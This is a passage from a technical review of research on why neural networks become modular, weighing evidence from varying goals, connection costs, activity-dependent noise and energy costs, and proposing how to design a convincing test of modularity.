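The team considered two explanations. One is that repeatedly switching between the same two goals favours networks tuned to exactly that switch. "L and R" and "L or R" both depend only on how many objects are present, so a non-modular network that computes this number can also switch goals by changing one bias. Separate parts for left and right would then give no extra advantage. The other explanation is that modular networks would do better, but the team's search couldn't find them.

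Results from other groups fit the second explanation somewhat better. Clune and colleagues also ran the retina task with varying goals, using nearly the same mutation rules as Kashtan and Alon, and got a higher Q when the goals changed fast enough. So repeatedly switching between two goals doesn't always lead to tuned, tangled networks. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that the mutation rule alone can determine whether modules evolve. Modules evolved only in special situations when mutations added random numbers to the interactions between components, but modular goals did produce modules when mutations multiplied the interactions by random numbers. Under multiplication, small interactions tend to stay small.

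Results from gene networks are also mixed. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts whose target pattern of gene activity keeps alternating because parasites adapt to them. Modularity didn't increase under any parameter setting, even when only half of the genes were involved in the interaction with parasites. An earlier model that did produce modules selected for two partly overlapping targets at once instead of alternating between them. The model in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* also selects for two patterns at once, and modularity rose more when random disturbances changed the networks' starting states more often.

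Starting the population from a hand-built modular network could help distinguish between the team's explanations. If the population stays modular under the repeated switch, the earlier search probably failed to find modular networks. If non-modular networks take over and adapt faster, tuning is the better explanation.

#### Goals drawn at random

If tuning is the problem, more varied goals should solve it. The team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same subtasks, so that no network trains on the same goal twice. For example, a network could receive images of two digits, x and y, and have to compute ax + by, with new values of a and b every few rounds of training. The network wouldn't receive a and b as inputs, so it could learn about them only from its errors.

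A reader of the proposal ran a small version with whole numbers between −8 and 8, which changed every 10 passes through the data. The last 10 of the 100 passes used a = b = 1, so that the final task was the same as for networks trained only on x + y. To measure modularity, the reader replaced one digit, kept the other, and calculated

change = |v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

where v and w are the lists of activations before and after, |v| is the length of v, and |v − w| is the distance between the two. In a modular network, the part that handles the unchanged digit should stay the same, so the change should be small. It averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over roughly four runs each. One or two further runs with varying goals failed to learn anything.

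The difference is encouraging, but this measure can't show that it comes from modules. Rotating the activations doesn't change lengths or distances, so a network that mixes two variables across two neurons gets the same value as one that keeps them in separate neurons. The value also falls when neurons have a large constant activation. If the activations change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the result is 0.28, but a third neuron that is always at 10 lowers it to 0.13. The reader was also unsatisfied with the measure and called measurement the main obstacle. Rerunning this experiment with ablations or a measure of information exchange would take little computation, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

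### What counts as a modular change of goal

A hypothesis about modularly varying goals also needs a definition of a modular change. The team found that earlier papers had relied on examples instead of a definition, so it proposed one. A change from task 1 to task 2 is modular if some network N₁ does well on task 1, some network N₂ does well on task 2, and their parameters differ only in a single module. For simplicity, the team took "does well" to mean reaching the lowest possible error in a network with many more parameters than the task needs. The switch from "L and R" to "L or R" is modular because N₁ and N₂ need to differ only in the part that combines the two answers.

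A commenter pointed out that almost any two tasks would qualify. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and recognising digits and classifying music each need only 100. N₁ can use one block of 100 parameters to recognise digits, and N₂ can use the same block to classify music. The other 900 parameters do nothing, so they can be identical in both networks. The change then counts as modular even though the tasks have no subtask in common.

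The commenter suggested two fixes. The first is to count a change as more modular if it requires fewer parameters, but this would mostly measure how difficult the easier task is. The second is to discard all irrelevant parameters before comparing the networks. This works in the example because N₁ and N₂ then have nothing in common. The commenter expected that people could still exploit the definition of "irrelevant". For instance, a network could contain both a digit recogniser and a music classifier, with a switch that lets the unused one affect the output very slightly. Both would then count as relevant, and changing the switch alone would turn N₁ into N₂.

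The team agreed that the second repair was more promising and hoped to define relevance by the information a module shares with the output. But the definition would still refer to "a single module", so applying it requires already knowing what a module is. If any set of parameters can count as a module, every change of goal is modular.

The definition also requires only that a suitable pair of modular networks exists, not that selection will favour it. The team argued that selection would favour modular networks because they have fewer parameters to change. If the relevant module contains a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. This explains why modular networks should adapt faster than typical tangled ones, but a tangled network tuned to a particular change might adapt just as fast. For now, experimenters can build tasks from explicit subtasks, as in the retina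 task, and include a control in which the goals change just as often but share no subtasks. If modularity rises in the control too, the cause is change in general.

### Connection costs

Organisms use resources to build and maintain connections, and signals take time and energy to travel along them. Clune and colleagues tested whether selection to reduce these demands can alone produce modules, even if the environment never changes. They evolved networks of at most 23 neurons, including the inputs, on "L and R" for 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per population and 50 runs per condition. In one condition, they selected networks only for accuracy. In the other, they also selected for a low sum of squared connection lengths, but applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

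The table gives medians, except for the two rows with percentages of runs. The last two rows come from a separate experiment.

| Measure | Accuracy only | Accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that solve each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
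| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The difference in Q is the weakest evidence here for a new division of labour. Networks with the connection cost had fewer connections, and sparse networks reach a higher Q by chance. Clune and colleagues used plain Q, which doesn't correct for this as Qm does. Two of their other results show the problem. The cost also raised Q on a task without separate subtasks, in which networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on. And among randomly generated networks, which hadn't evolved to do any task, those with a lower connection cost tended to have a higher Q. Some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 would therefore appear in any network with a low connection cost. However, networks with the cost had a higher Q on the retina task than on the task without subtasks, so the structure of the task also mattered.

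The neurons that solve one side perfectly are much better evidence, because Clune and colleagues identified them by what they compute, and a network doesn't get them just by having fewer connections. The percentages also show that a network can have one kind of modularity without the other. In at least 17% of the runs with the cost, the best partition separated the left and right inputs, but the network had no pair of neurons that solved the two sides perfectly.

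Clune and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They placed the inputs at random to test whether the connection cost, which was higher for longer connections, had grouped the left inputs simply because they were close together. The median Q was still 0.35. A cost based on the number of connections also produced modularity. Replacing the cost with a random second objective didn't raise modularity. Neither did making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one, though this didn't reduce the number of connections either.

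The experiment on adaptation used only networks with perfect accuracy, so a difference in initial skill can't explain the result. But getting 50 such networks for "L and R" took 320 runs without the cost and 110 with it, so the two groups are selected samples. The cost also still applied after the goal changed, and networks with the cost had fewer parameters to adjust. Faster adaptation could therefore come from small size as well as from modularity. A better comparison would include networks that are equally small but differ in modularity. Researchers could produce them by selecting for structure directly, as *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) does on the retina task.

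Lower cost doesn't always go with higher modularity. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes evolved recurrent networks that forecast a chaotic system. The best networks stayed within a narrow range of modularity, even as evolution kept finding lower-cost networks in that range. The link between cost and modularity may therefore depend on what the task requires.

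### A higher Q with the same division of work

A small network shows how a connection cost could raise Q without separating any functions. Suppose a network has four independent inputs with the same variance, four hidden neurons without an activation function, and four outputs. The outputs have to be

- y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄
- y₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄
- y₃ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄
- y₄ = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄

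A dense network can do this with all 32 possible connections, each with a weight of about +0.71 or −0.71. No partition of this network has a Q above 0.

A sparse network needs only 16 connections, with weights of +1 or −1. Its hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, x₃ + x₄ and x₃ − x₄, and each output adds or subtracts two of them. If we put x₁, x₂, the first two hidden neurons, y₁ and y₂ in one module and the other neurons in a second, 12 of the 16 connections lie inside modules. Each module has half the total degree, so Q is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

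A penalty on the number of connections would favour the sparse network, and Q would rise from 0 to at least 0.25. But removing the two hidden neurons of either module in the sparse network removes half the variance of every output, and so does removing any two hidden neurons in the dense one. The modules in the sparse network handle different inputs, but neither is more important for one output than for another. A researcher who reported only Q would conclude that the penalty had made the network more modular, even though ablation would show no change in how the outputs depend on its parts.

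The earlier results on L1 penalties and pruning show the same problem in trained networks, where n-cut fell partly because there were fewer or smaller weights. Connection costs may still separate functions, but testing this requires a measure that doesn't improve automatically when connections disappear.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* comes closer to this. The study trained networks on five calculation rules, silenced each weight in turn, and recorded how much the output for each rule changed. Its score is high if the important weights each matter mainly for one rule. In the deepest of three blocks of weights, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.481 with a weak L1 penalty. A penalty five times as strong raised it to 0.883, and doubling that penalty made no further difference (0.874). An L2 penalty had a much weaker effect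 than L1. Each condition had 30 runs.

This is better evidence than a rise in Q that sparsity promotes specialisation, because small weights can be just as unspecialised as large ones. But each rule has its own outputs, and the first block of weights, furthest from the outputs, remained only weakly specialised, so part of the specialisation may come from the layout of the outputs, as with the separate sums in the experiment by Csordás and colleagues. The study also measured the accuracy of extracted parts relative to the whole network they came from, which doesn't show whether networks with and without the penalty were equally accurate. The score applies to single weights, so it doesn't show whether those weights form groups that exchange little information.

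### Noise that grows with activity

The noise in real neurons tends to grow with their activity. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether such noise produces modules. Their networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned four unrelated functions, each with one input and one output. During training, Qian et al. added random noise to each activation h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. If α is 0, the noise is the same at every level of activity. If α is 1, it resembles the Poisson noise of real neurons, and if α is 2, its standard deviation is proportional to |h|.

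To look for modules, Qian and colleagues compared the neurons in a layer by their incoming weights. They took the absolute values of the weights, scaled each neuron's weight vector to the same length, and calculated how similar each pair of neurons was. They then found the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian of these similarities, as in spectral clustering. If a layer has four groups with separate sources of input, four eigenvalues are near 0 and the rest are near 1. The gap between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues therefore measures how clearly the layer divides into four groups.

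Networks developed four clear groups with α at 1 or 2, but not with α at 0 or without noise. Qian and colleagues explain this by calculating how much error the noise adds in a network with one hidden layer:

added error = σ² Σ w² |h|^α

Here σ sets the strength of the noise, and the sum runs over all outgoing weights w of the hidden neurons. With α = 0, this is an L2 penalty, which is no lower for separate tracks than for mixed ones. In the earlier example with u and v, the squared output weights add up to 2 whether the hidden neurons mix the two variables or keep them apart. When the noise depends on activity, mixing can increase the penalty. In a tangled network, irrelevant inputs may influence an output along several paths whose effects cancel exactly, but any noise those inputs produce doesn't cancel.

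Adding the product of squared weights and squared activations to the training error, without any noise, also produced modules, but a standard L2 penalty did not. Penalising activity alone produced modules but left some neurons permanently inactive. The L1 penalty made networks so sparse that the eigenvalues became unstable, which shows that a treatment can make a measure unusable as well as inflate it. Dropout also produced modules, and Qian and colleagues note that it acts as noise whose variance grows with the square of the activation. This could be another reason Filan and colleagues found more clusterable weights after dropout.

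The treatment penalises weights and the measure uses weights, so the result has the same potential flaw as the one on connection costs. But another experiment makes this much less worrying. Qian and colleagues changed the task so that the network had to mix two of the variables, either before or after computing the four functions. With early mixing, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. With late mixing, the network kept four separate groups until the last layer. The penalty was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

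The measure has other limits. Scaling a hidden neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down doesn't affect the score of its own layer, but it can change the score of the next. The first layer's score can't change this way because its inputs are fixed, and Qian and colleagues used that layer to compare noise levels. Four groups in every layer also don't guarantee four tracks through the network, since a group in one layer could draw on parts of several groups in the layer before. The published pictures of the weights help to check for this, but silencing each track and checking all four outputs would test it more directly.

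Stronger noise widened the gap between the eigenvalues but increased the error on test data, even with the noise switched off. A network with very noisy neurons might look modular partly because it has failed to learn part of the task. With enough data, networks trained with the new penalty were more robust to noise than networks trained with L2. However, the penalty comes from a formula for the damage done by noise, so it might improve robustness directly, without creating modules.

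Whether modules appear also depends on the amount of data. The number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly as D × mᴰ, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed along each one. If m were 10, four inputs would require about 40,000 examples and six would require about 6 million. An experimenter who finds no modules may therefore just have used too little data.

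### Is an energy cost necessary?

The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and it saves some when fewer neurons are active at a time. Using separate neurons for different tasks is one way to keep fewer active, so modules might be a response to the limited energy supply. Han and colleagues ablated neurons in language models and found separate sets for different domains, although nothing in the models' training penalises the number of active neurons. They argue that metabolic pressure therefore isn't necessary for functional specialisation, which counts against it as a general explanation.

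This is a claim about necessity, so it requires only one good counterexample, and the separation between language and formal reasoning is a fairly strong one. But the argument depends on brains and models having the same property. Neuroscientists identify large regions that respond to a domain, whereas Han and colleagues selected 0.1% of a model's neurons by their estimated effect on answers. They also assigned tasks to domains partly from general knowledge of each brain network, because many of the 46 tasks have not been tested on people's brains.

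The argument also requires that training included no substitute for pressure to save energy. Developers often use weight penalties, and some use dropout, which can produce modules in small networks. Neither is a pressure to save energy, but if one of them caused the specialisation, the models would show that some pressure of this general kind is needed. Training otherwise identical models with and without each pressure would test this.

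Even if modularity can arise without energy costs, they may still have contributed to it in brains. Researchers could measure the effect of such costs by adding an activity penalty to a language model's training and checking whether the ablation results become more selective at equal accuracy.

Han and colleagues suggest that the need to avoid interference might be enough to produce modules. A model that reads a detective novel has to keep track of grammar, motives and physical evidence at the same time, and learning about one shouldn't overwrite what it knows about another. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the amount of interference. GPT-2 lacked the finer divisions found in the larger models, but it differs from them in size, training data and ability. Han and colleagues also compare the similarity between brains and models to convergent evolution, such as echolocation in bats and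 whales. The comparison is imperfect because language models learn from text that people wrote, whereas bats didn't learn echolocation from whales. Some of the models' organisation could come from how that text is organised.

### Designing a convincing test

In a convincing test, researchers would choose their measure of modularity before training any networks. They would publish the elements they plan to group, the rule for choosing a partition, the number of modules and the main score. For a hypothesis about communication, the main score could be information exchange, with noise set to a fixed fraction of each neuron's typical activation. For a hypothesis about function, it could be a double dissociation between subtasks. Choosing the score after training would be risky because there are so many scores that one will probably rise under almost any treatment.

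The treatment also must not change the score unless it changes how the network divides its work. Researchers can check this by applying the treatment to networks whose division they know, such as the combined pair of separately trained networks suggested earlier and a network built to mix everything. Removing connections that don't affect the computation should leave the score almost unchanged. Researchers should also train networks without the cost, then remove connections until these networks have as many as the ones trained with it. If they score as high as the networks trained with the cost, sparsity explains the result, and there is no need to assume that the cost changed how the networks learned to divide their work.

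Researchers should test each treatment on a task with separate subtasks and on one without, as Clune and colleagues did. A score that rises equally on both doesn't show that the modules follow the subtasks. The null model can be shuffled copies of each network for Q or n-cut, as in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, and random groups of the same size for ablations. The treatment may change the null model's score too, so researchers should check whether it increases the advantage over the null model.

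Tests of what causes modularity should compare networks that perform equally well. Soligo and colleagues kept raising the connection cost after the modules in their reinforcement learning agents had become fully isolated. The agents came to rely only on information about the goal, and beyond a certain point both their sparsity and their reward collapsed. A comparison at one arbitrary connection cost could therefore reflect failure at the task. Researchers should test several connection costs and compare networks with the same accuracy on new data. They should also report how many runs failed to reach that accuracy, since discarding failures can make the remaining networks unrepresentative.

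Finally, researchers should report several measures for the same networks, including those that disagree with the main one. Béna and Goodman's results showed that a moderate rise in Q can't replace the other scores. If information exchange falls but removing any module still harms every subtask, the treatment has separated the modules without giving them different functions. If Q rises above its null-model value while exchange and ablation results stay the same, the treatment has changed only the wiring.
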